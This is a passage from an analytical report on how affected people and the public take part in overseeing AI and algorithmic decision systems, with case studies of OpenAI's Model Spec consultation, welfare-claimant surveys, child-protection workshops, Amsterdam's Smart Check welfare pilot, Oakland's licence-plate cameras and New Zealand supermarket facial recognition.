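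OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It concentrated on preferences shared across the participants and left disagreement to future research. That is a sensible place to start, but it means that a view held by 15% of the participants would probably not have led to a proposal.

OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt a change to a rule that ranked higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Users can override the lower rules, for example by asking for a different tone, but they can't override the highest ones. The public therefore had the least influence on the rules that users can't change. OpenAI has a reason to limit that influence, because the highest rules are mostly meant to prevent serious harm, and someone who ranks four replies has little information about such risks.

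### Who kept the final say

None of these processes gave the participants control over the result. The table shows what happened after they had given their views.

| Process | Did participants say whether they accepted the result? | Who had the final say? |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | No, the annotators had only supplied the ratings | The developer who composes the jury |
| Bergman and colleagues | There was no retrained model for them to judge | Any developer who uses the rules |
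| Huang and colleagues | The tests covered bias and ability, not acceptance | The researchers, and Anthropic for its products |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No, OpenAI did not check the final proposals with them | OpenAI's internal review |

OpenAI lists legitimacy among the project's limitations, because people may find it hard to understand a process with so many automated parts. It also admits that its proposals may not match what participants meant. It could have checked this by showing participants the new wording, or replies from a model trained on it. In the Facebook experiment, people's view of a decision depended mostly on whether they agreed with it. If chatbots are similar, participants' reactions to actual replies would be better evidence of acceptance than their opinion of the survey.

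The arrangement has not changed much since. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from many departments approve the final text. OpenAI also says that public feedback has led to many changes. In October it reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and support for human agency. OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct its models (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy of rules "fundamentally unchanged" (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

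OpenAI published the October revision and then asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). People may find the process fairer because OpenAI asked them, even if nothing changes, like the students who gave their opinion too late to affect their goal. But the company revises the Spec regularly, so comments on this version could influence the next one.

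Anthropic heard from many more people in a study published in March 2026, in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team behind such research turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour. People outside the company also contributed to its constitution for Claude, which it replaced with a new version in January 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution*). But interviews don't give people a vote on the constitution, and this study reached only people who already used Claude. It would have missed both a welfare claimant whose caseworker uses Claude and anyone who distrusts AI companies too much to sign up.

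In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Publishing a draft gives outsiders time to object before training starts, but it doesn't oblige Microsoft to listen.

There are decent arguments for leaving the final decision with a developer. OpenAI points out that participants judged each reply in isolation, without considering, for example, whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate voters on a large scale. A developer can also protect a minority when the majority doesn't care about them. A binding public vote would not have helped the fifteen annotators, who would have lost 85 to 15. They would gain more from a rule requiring the developer to answer their objection before using the reply in training, or from the right to appoint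 someone to the internal review.

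## What do marginalised groups say they would accept?

Developers who collect ratings learn which replies people prefer, but not whether those people want the system at all or whom they would trust to oversee it. A welfare office that relies on opinion polls can also miss what claimants think, because most respondents don't claim benefits. Some researchers have instead asked people with more at stake, such as benefit claimants and parents investigated by a child protection agency.

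### Welfare claimants and faster decisions

AI can speed up decisions on benefits, but some systems turn down more people who are entitled to benefits. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how they would weigh speed against accuracy (*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, 2025).

In the first of three experiments, a representative sample of 987 Americans read that public servants need eight weeks to decide on a claim. An AI program would be one to six weeks faster but wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. For each of 36 combinations of speed and error, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The second experiment was similar, with 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households.

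Some participants answered for themselves, and others predicted the other group's answers. The British participants earned a little extra for accurate predictions.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful rejections people would accept for a decision one week sooner | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| How much less willing claimants were than others to let the AI decide | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
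| Non-claimants' predictions of claimants' answers | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' predictions of non-claimants' answers | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not significant) |

A gap of about six points on a 100-point scale is modest, but an ordinary poll would hide most of it. Claimants made up about a fifth of the American sample, so the overall average was about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. A designer who set the system's speed and error rate to match the overall average would mostly be following the preferences of people who will never use it.

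Asking non-claimants to imagine being claimants doesn't solve this. The American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by about as much as the two groups differed, so they seem to have assumed that claimants felt much as they did. In Britain, non-claimants did no better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew claimants or expected to claim soon. An oversight board therefore shouldn't assume that a member with friends who claim knows what claimants want.

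Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. The British results clearly support this, but the American claimants also made large errors. In the third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, and claimants misjudged how much non-claimants cared about accuracy by about as much as non-claimants misjudged how much claimants cared about speed. The evidence that non-claimants misread claimants is firmer, since this happened in all three experiments.

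Claimants in the third experiment gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, although claimants are the ones who wait for the money. They also gave accuracy slightly less weight. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about something the experiment left out. It could be an objection to AI itself, since British participants overall slightly preferred a public servant even when the AI was just as fast and accurate.

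The AI in the first two experiments was never more accurate than the public servants, so claimants' stronger preference for public servants may not mean that they trust caseworkers. Claimants whom a caseworker has wrongly turned down might answer differently if the AI made fewer mistakes.

### An appeal that changed little

The British experiment also tested one form of oversight by telling half the participants that a claimant could appeal to a public servant against the AI's decision. They believed this, but it did not make them significantly more willing to let the AI decide. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the effect was most likely about 2 points out of 100, and at most about 4. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), a summary from the organisation behind the study, says that the appeal slightly increased trust. That is a generous reading, because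 the result could be due to chance.

Job seekers in the hiring experiment valued an appeal much more than the British participants did. The job seekers saw systems with and without an appeal side by side, whereas each British participant saw an appeal with either every program or none. Dong and colleagues give the result for claimants and non-claimants together, so the appeal may have mattered more to one group than to the other.

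### Attitudes to AI and attitudes to oversight

Most surveys of marginalised groups ask about AI in general. Haimson (2025), in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, describes a University of Michigan survey of over 700 Americans. The researchers asked people how they felt about AI, whether they planned to use it, and whether they thought it would improve their lives or jobs. They recruited extra transgender, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority participants to compare groups.

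Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes. Transgender people were more negative than cisgender people, and disabled people, especially those who were neurodivergent or had a mental health condition, were more negative than nondisabled people. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for personal advice, cites a second study with the same result for transgender and nonbinary people.

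Black participants in the Michigan survey viewed AI more positively than white participants did, but results for race vary between studies. Non-white participants trusted AI more in *From tools to thieves* (2025), while *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a survey in which Black respondents were less likely to choose an AI over a human provider. Attitudes also depend on what the AI is used for. The University of Michigan School of Information (2025) reports that racial minorities and disabled people were less comfortable than others with AI meant to recognise emotions.

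The Michigan questions about AI in general don't show what kind of oversight people would accept. Some nonbinary patients who dislike AI may want a doctor to check every result. Others may expect the doctor to treat them no better than the AI would, or want the hospital not to use AI at all. Black respondents' doubts about a doctor who reviews an AI's treatment plan suggest that people who like AI in general may still dislike a particular way of using it.

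Haimson recommends that institutions tell people when they use AI and let them opt out without penalty, and that developers be willing to listen if a community says no. These sensible proposals are his own, and the survey did not ask participants whether an opt-out would satisfy them.

### Reading about past discrimination

An institution that wants to win over people it has treated badly might start by admitting what it did. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, tested how information about discrimination affects people's views of a biased algorithm. All 716 American participants read about a company whose hiring algorithm gave Black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. About half first read two paragraphs on how employers have discriminated against Black applicants,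 in the past and today.

The table shows average agreement with positive statements about the algorithm, on a scale from −3 to 3, calculated from the researchers' statistical model. "Other" means everyone who did not identify as white.

| | White, without the text | White, with the text | Other, without the text | Other, with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scores are fair | −1.32 | −1.59 | −1.56 | −1.17 |
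| The process is fair | −1.11 | −1.47 | −1.46 | −1.08 |
| It respects applicants | −1.34 | −1.57 | −1.35 | −1.04 |
| I trust it | −1.27 | −1.55 | −1.48 | −1.29 |

Everyone disliked the algorithm, but the text made white participants more critical of it and the other participants less critical. The other participants also became less inclined to say that the company shouldn't use it. The shifts are small, and some of those within each group could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence, on all four measures, that the two groups reacted differently.

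Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people of human bias may make an algorithm seem more objective to them, even when it discriminates against them. Explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions made little difference. If this is right, a company that admits its recruiters have discriminated could make it more acceptable to replace them with a biased algorithm, even to the people the algorithm harms.

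The story in the experiment didn't include a human overseer, so the experiment doesn't show how such an admission would affect trust in one. The "other" group was also very mixed. Only 127 of its 344 members were Black, though the researchers got consistent results when they used finer racial categories.

### Workshops on child protection

Workshops let people question the whole arrangement instead of choosing from a survey's preset answers. The most detailed workshops concern child protection in the United States, where some agencies use predictive risk models. These models use government records to estimate how likely a child is to be abused or neglected, mostly to help workers decide which reports to investigate.

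For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops with 83 people, including families, agency employees and service providers. The researchers found that participants were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions largely because they distrusted the existing system. The paper recommends more transparency and better communication.

In *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020), participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they found it threatening to tell a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child to care, and they wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool. An agency could offer the visit without mentioning the statistic or the tool, but it would then be winning acceptance by hiding what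 people object to.

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked more directly whether agencies should use such models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents who had dealt with the agencies. Most participants were Black or Latina women. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and five agreed. Twenty-six participants did not trust the agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

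One parent had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency responded by investigating her and removing her child. She expected parents to have to contend with a risk model as well as the agency, saying "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". A caseworker overseeing the model would hardly reassure her, because the caseworker works for the agency that took her child.

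The two sets of workshops led to different advice partly because the researchers asked different questions. According to Stapleton and colleagues, the earlier team was helping an agency develop a model and asked about particular design choices. Stapleton's team worked independently and left open whether to have a model. They also recruited 13 people through an organisation for affected parents, which may have made their participants more critical than most. Neither project can show how common these views are among the families agencies investigate.

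### What people asked for

Participants in Stapleton's workshops also made many suggestions, which fall into six kinds.

| Kind of demand | What participants suggested |
|---|---|
| Recourse | Data that helps parents disprove an agency's false claims, and advice drawn from families who have successfully fought a case |
| Information | Regular tests of the models for racial bias, and data on caseworkers, foster homes and people who report families |
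| A known human | Caseworkers with children or life experience, more diverse staff, more time for each case, no full automation |
| Independence from the agency | More control for families over policy, data and technology, and researchers who work with families, if necessary against the agency |
| Power to stop the system | Strict limits on use, for example no risk scores in decisions about removing children, or no models at all |
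| Repair of past harm | Money paid directly to families, and changes to laws that hurt poor and Black families |

The requests for recourse go further than a right to appeal. Parents already have far less information than the agency, and an appeal may not help them much if they can't show that its records are wrong.

Participants also wanted a different kind of information from what institutions usually publish. Stapleton and colleagues stress that participants asked for data about the agency, not more transparency about the models. One participant, who had been in foster care and now ran a private agency, said that six open cases on a family's record meant the agency had failed to help six times. When an administrator proposed calling families "high need" instead of "high risk", many others replied that who gave the label and what they did with it mattered more.

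Participants described the sort of person they wanted as a caseworker, such as someone who had raised children. They also wanted caseworkers to have fewer cases and better training. A parent may be no better off with a sympathetic caseworker who has no time to listen. Lighter caseloads and better training wouldn't satisfy the demand for independence, because caseworkers would still work for the agency.

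Participants also questioned whether the researchers were independent. One suspected that the inventors of the models were running the workshops to prepare for critics' objections. A parent asked, "What is the point of all this data-driven focus mess?" Institutions that consult affected people are likely to meet similar suspicion, particularly if they have already bought the system.

### Can an algorithm repair past harm?

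Participants mostly thought of repair as money and legal reform. Some scholars instead propose affirmative algorithms, which deliberately favour groups that have suffered discrimination. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, tested this idea in two experiments with 1,193 people, one on job interviews and one on bail. In both, the algorithm advising the human decision-makers favoured historically marginalised groups, favoured historically privileged groups or treated everyone equally. A fourth version gave no information about whether the algorithm favoured any group.

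People of all groups liked equal treatment and rejected an algorithm that favoured the privileged, but they divided over an affirmative algorithm, which favoured the disadvantaged. In the bail experiment, participants from racial minorities rated the affirmative algorithm as highly as equal treatment, while majority participants rated it as badly as the discriminatory algorithm. In the hiring experiment, liberals and conservatives split in the same way. Telling participants that past decisions had been unjust did not narrow the split, apparently because people disagree about who, if anyone, is marginalised.

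An institution that uses an affirmative algorithm could therefore lose support among the majority without gaining much among minorities, who liked equal treatment just as well. That doesn't settle whether repair is owed, or show that equal treatment by an algorithm would satisfy the parents in the workshops, who worried about how often agencies investigate families like theirs.

### Refusing the system

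Some people would not accept a system even with better oversight. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of ending up in the juvenile justice system, and they blocked it. Stapleton and colleagues support such refusals in child protection, arguing that better hiring, legal reform and direct payments would deal with the problems that led agencies to buy the models.

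An agency that asks only which safeguards people prefer can easily miss that some people don't want the system at all. Someone who wants no risk model may still choose the strictest safeguard on the list, and the agency may then report that she supports the model with that safeguard. The hiring experiment has a similar problem, because job seekers could not reject both systems.

The main argument against refusing a model is that the alternative may be worse, because decisions would stay with caseworkers, whom most workshop participants did not trust to be unbiased. A few participants thought a model could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania adopted its tool in 2016 partly for this reason.

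The county's records do not support that hope. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), if the county had let the tool decide alone between August 2016 and May 2018, it would have investigated 68% of Black children and 50% of white children. The workers' decisions were less unequal than the tool's recommendations. This counts in favour of the parents who opposed such tools, but also of the caseworkers they distrusted. The comparison doesn't show which investigations were justified, and another county's tool or workers might do better or worse.

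Several participants suggested using a model only to offer help, which would avoid some of the objections. Others feared this would bring more families to the agency's attention. One caseworker said the people who get reported are the ones with the most contact with public services. An offer of help from the agency may give these families another reason to stay away.

### Disagreement within groups

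Participants disagreed about refusal, as they did about support. In one workshop, the four participants, all child protection workers, agreed that it would be best to abolish the whole system. Several parents who were very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform it instead. One parent wanted to abolish the models but keep the agencies. Two of the workers still saw a use for the models, even though they wanted to abolish the agencies.

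People also disagree about what would make a model fair. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues interviewed 12 parents and social workers about a system that predicts child maltreatment. The interviewees slightly preferred a model that was equally accurate for different groups, but agreed on little when they compared individual families.

Stapleton's workshops largely left out the children the system is meant to protect. The researchers excluded anyone under 18 and recruited only a few people who had been in foster care or adopted. Parents and children often want the same thing, and a needless investigation can hurt both. But a child whose parents are dangerous needs someone to investigate, and those parents may want the agency to stay away. Former foster children might therefore put more weight than parents do on cases an agency missed, and a panel of only parents could overlook that concern.

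### An experiment nobody seems to have run

These studies don't show whether affected people care more about who the overseer is or what the overseer can do. A brief search found no experiment that varies both and reports a marginalised group's answers separately. Gaozhao and colleagues varied the race of a welfare reviewer but not the reviewer's powers. Yurrita and colleagues varied how a human and an AI shared a decision about holiday rentals but not the human's background. Dong and colleagues offered claimants an appeal to a public servant but didn't describe that person further.

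Researchers could run such an experiment with welfare claimants fairly cheaply. Each claimant would choose between two appeal reviewers, who could differ in background (former claimant or career official), employer (the welfare office or someone else) and power (to overturn the AI's decision or only comment on it). Claimants should also be able to say that they want no AI in the process. If they preferred a former claimant only when she could overturn decisions, a welfare office would gain little by putting one on an advisory panel.

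## What happened when affected people were given a say?

People can say in a survey or workshop which oversight they would accept, but nobody has to act on their answers. Some institutions have gone further and consulted affected people, or bodies meant to speak for them, about a particular system. Amsterdam asked benefit recipients about an AI model for checking welfare applications, and a citizens' commission in Oakland, California, reviewed the city's police cameras. In New Zealand, a supermarket company tried out facial recognition while the privacy regulator investigated and Māori experts objected.

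### Why Dutch benefit recipients expected the worst

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance. In 2019 it came out that the government had been using an algorithm to pick out likely fraudsters among these parents. Over six years the government had wrongly accused tens of thousands of them, mostly migrants or migrants' children, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

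By the end of 2025, officials had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). An initial check had missed about 14,740 of them, whom officials recognised only in a fuller assessment that allowed more time, used more information and gave parents more room to tell their story. This is some evidence that giving people a say can make decisions more accurate, though the extra time and information may explain much of the difference.

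Amnesty International found that the algorithm adapted itself over time "with no meaningful human oversight". But more human oversight might not have helped much, because the tax office's staff were part of the problem. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the office for using parents' second nationality when deciding whom to investigate (DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021)). In a separate case about a list of suspected fraudsters, an internal investigation found that staff had been told to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud (WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022)).

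Amsterdam's welfare recipients also had local reasons for distrust. Until 2007, the city visited every applicant at home. It later used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

### Smart Check and its safeguards

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank statements and summon the applicant, and they sometimes visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

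In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, which would save an estimated €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and flagged those that scored above 0.56.

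The city took more precautions than most:

- It left out gender and nationality, and tried to leave out characteristics that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.
- It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and later gave journalists the code.
- It tested for bias and consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of which approved.
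- It put three employees between the model and a decision. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, one employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated and a third decided. The city also trained staff not to rely too much on the model.

In theory, this is stronger human oversight than the hospital's promise that a doctor will check the scan, but all three employees worked for the city's welfare service.

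### What the Participation Council could do

Amsterdam already had a body that represented welfare recipients. Amsterdam City Council's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that set up the Participation Council, allowed up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for recipients speaking for themselves, and the rest were for organisations that represent them. City staff who worked on welfare could not join. The city executive appointed members nominated by the council, and could choose someone else only if the council repeatedly failed to nominate anyone. The city also had to make sure that members' benefits did not suffer because they served.

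The council had much more independence than power. It could advise on policy, whether or not the city had asked, but not on individual cases. The executive had to explicitly consider the advice but could then reject it. One of the council's official purposes was to increase support for how the city carried out welfare law, a slightly awkward task for a body that might need to oppose the city's approach.

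City employees presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members objected that the model used year of birth, which they considered discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

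They also called the model disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. This is a good argument about fraud. If a city investigates 7 in 100 applicants, roughly the share caseworkers flagged, at least four of the seven must be innocent of fraud, however accurate the model is. The argument is weaker for honest mistakes, which Smart Check was also meant to catch before they turned into debts.

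The city removed age and some other variables, but went ahead with the model. The Participation Council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have backed the idea, because there was "too much emotion in that group". He may be right, but the members had also predicted that the model might discriminate, which the city could test.

Elected politicians had even less influence at this stage. The city told members of its elected council about the project only in March 2023, the month it had planned to start the pilot.

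### Four ways to measure bias

The city first ran the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the journalists analysed the results. The table compares the first model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
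| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth because a larger share of the model's flags against them were mistaken.

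The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. That is a reasonable aim, but the second measure makes the gap look smaller than the third does. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. By the third, which covers only people who needed no investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. An honest applicant might well care more about the third measure.

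No model can satisfy every measure of fairness if groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. Someone therefore has to choose which measures to satisfy, and that choice depends more on values than on statistics. Benefit recipients could have made it just as well as officials could, once someone had explained the options.

### How the bias changed direction

To correct the first model, the city changed how much each past case counted. Among applications that had needed investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applications that had not needed investigating. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and errors.

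The table shows which groups faced more wrongful flags at each stage.

| Stage | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch (30% more likely), non-Western (almost twice as likely) | Men (14% more likely) |
| Corrected model, in testing | Almost no difference | Men |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women (22% more likely) |

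In testing, the corrected model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so the city piloted it on nearly 1,600 real applications over several months in 2023. In the pilot, the model flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The journalists also found that it wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, a bias the city had not looked for.

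The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and made fewer wrongful flags, while the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published the figures behind its analysis. But "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias result. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would then mean about 18 more wrongful flags, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The same 22% gap would be harder to dismiss as chance if the model wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants.

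### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate whom the city had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. He argued that correcting the model for one group could hide unfairness to a smaller one, such as migrant women, and that the city had not shown that it needed the model. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year of testing. The elected council endorsed the decision in April 2024. By then the city had spent roughly half a million euros.

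The Participation Council got the result it had asked for 20 months earlier, but its advice did not stop the pilot. The city had made the absence of discrimination a condition for continuing, and an elected politician enforced that condition. He expected other parties to criticise him if the model turned out to be biased.

Screening went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. When journalists put this to van der Vliet, she replied, "But we have always said that." She had opposed the AI without ever endorsing the caseworkers it would have replaced. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

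Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode changed trust among the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. Stopping the pilot and opening the code to journalists may have earned the city some credit. But van der Vliet and other advocates said the city should have spent its effort on other problems, including benefits that lag behind prices and its suspicious treatment of claimants.

### Who appoints the new council

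Amsterdam City Council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found it was not working properly (*Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024). The executive had proposed the abolition in December, weeks after the pilot ended, but there is no evidence that the two were connected.

A year later the city created a successor under Amsterdam City Council's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The new council can still only advise, and the executive must weigh its advice. The biggest change was in how members are appointed. The executive chose the first members, and a selection committee, half of it picked by the city, nominates people for later vacancies. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The official reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes every member who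 took part in the dispute over Smart Check.

In October 2025 Amsterdam opened seats on its Participatiewet advisory council to people with relevant experience or expertise who are neither benefit recipients nor their representatives. Amsterdam City Council's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) aims to keep at least six of up to twelve seats for recipients and their organisations. The new members may well improve the advice, but claimants who distrust the city now have less control over who speaks for them.

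The Dutch national government intends to keep using automated tools to select cases for checking. In a June letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the Ministry of the Interior calls discrimination an inherent risk of such tools and admits that testing for it is not yet routine. The government relies on an employee always handling a selected case before anyone makes a decision. But the agencies surveyed don't mention in their decisions that a tool selected the case, so people can hardly contest its role.

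### Oakland's privacy commission and the licence-plate cameras

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission reviews surveillance technology that city departments, including the police, want to use. When the city passed its surveillance ordinance in 2018, the ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* described the law as requiring "review and approval" by both the commission and the City Council, but only the council's approval is binding. A department must first submit its proposed rules and an assessment of the technology's impact to the commission, which recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the proposal. The council then decides whether the benefits outweigh the costs and any harm to civil liberties.

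Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the at-large council member and one for the mayor. Two were vacant in November 2025, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2025). Unlike Amsterdam's Participation Council, the commission reserves no seats for the people whom the technology affects most, such as immigrants or residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods.

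In 2025 the Oakland police wanted a new contract with Flock Safety, a company whose cameras photograph the licence plates of passing cars and store them in a database that officers can search. Critics feared that immigration authorities could get hold of the data, even though Oakland, as a sanctuary city, limits its cooperation with them. In October the commission voted 4–2 against the proposal on privacy grounds, Piedmont Exedra reports.

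The proposal then went to the City Council's public safety committee, where more than 100 people signed up to speak, most of them opposed. After more than three hours, the committee split 2–2, which blocked the contract for the moment (Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025)). People who wait hours to speak are not a representative sample, so the turnout doesn't show what most residents wanted.

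The full council approved the cameras in December (Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025)). According to Particle News' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License Plate Camera Network*, the vote was 7–1 for a two-year contract worth about $2 million. It kept about 290 plate readers in operation and allowed up to 40 cameras that can turn and zoom. The council also added conditions:

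- The city may not share data with immigration authorities, or for other states' investigations into reproductive or gender-related care.
- Any new data-sharing arrangement needs a "two-key" approval.
- Independent auditors must check the system every quarter.
- The city must invite competing bids within 18 months.

These conditions meet some of the privacy objections, though pressure from residents may have mattered as much as the commission's vote. The commission was weaker after the dispute. Particle News also reports resignations from the commission and a lawsuit alleging improper data sharing.

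The next proposal came within months. Minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission's Agenda* (2026) show five members voting at a June 2026 meeting that also covered the police's annual report on plate readers and their policy for using them. In July, residents commenting on the City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology* objected that the police now wanted to search the data for more reasons, and one urged the council to reconsider the whole contract. If residents accepted the cameras because of the conditions attached in December, a wider search policy could weaken that acceptance, even if those conditions stayed in place.

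### Facial recognition in New Zealand supermarkets

In 2024, Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket co-operative, tested facial recognition in 25 stores. Cameras compared every shopper's face with the store's own watchlist of people linked to violence or other seriously harmful behaviour. When the system found a likely match, two trained employees had to confirm it before anyone acted. Shoppers had no vote on the trial, though they could go to another supermarket if one was nearby.

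New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, investigated the trial and reported in June 2025 that it had complied with the Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high because the cameras scanned everyone, but found the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. The system deleted almost all images within a minute, stores did not share their watchlists, and staff could not add children to them. Evaluators estimated that serious harmful behaviour fell by 16%.

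The human check screened out almost a third of the system's alerts. The system scanned faces about 226 million times and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. But the check also failed in April 2024, when staff at a supermarket in Rotorua mistook a Māori woman for a known thief and told her to leave. The company apologised and blamed human error, though it hardly mattered to her whether the camera or the employees had been wrong first.

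Some experts among Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, had warned of such mistakes. Karaitiana Taiuru, a specialist in Māori data ethics, argued that systems developed overseas are likely to misidentify Māori because they were trained on too few Māori faces. Webster partly shared this concern. He could not be certain that the company had dealt with possible bias against Māori and Pacific people, and he expected it to monitor how skin tone affected accuracy.

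### Who has authority over Māori data?

The experts' other objection would remain even if the system never made a mistake. Te Mana Raraunga, a network of Māori researchers and practitioners, holds that Māori should govern Māori data, a claim known as Māori data sovereignty. It defines Māori data as information from or about Māori people, language, culture, resources and environments.

It rests partly on the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and many Māori chiefs signed in 1840. The Māori text guarantees *tino rangatiratanga* (roughly, full chiefly authority) over *taonga* (treasured things). Taiuru and others count facial images as taonga because a face carries a person's ancestry and the head is sacred in Māori culture. On this view, the data concerns a family and a tribe as well as an individual, so a shopper who walks past a warning sign at the door can consent at most for herself.

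Webster and the Māori experts could therefore both be right. He asked whether a company had followed a law that mainly protects individuals, while they asked whether the company, or the state that wrote the law, had the authority to decide. A finding of compliance is strong evidence that the company followed the law, but it doesn't settle whether the company or the state had that authority.

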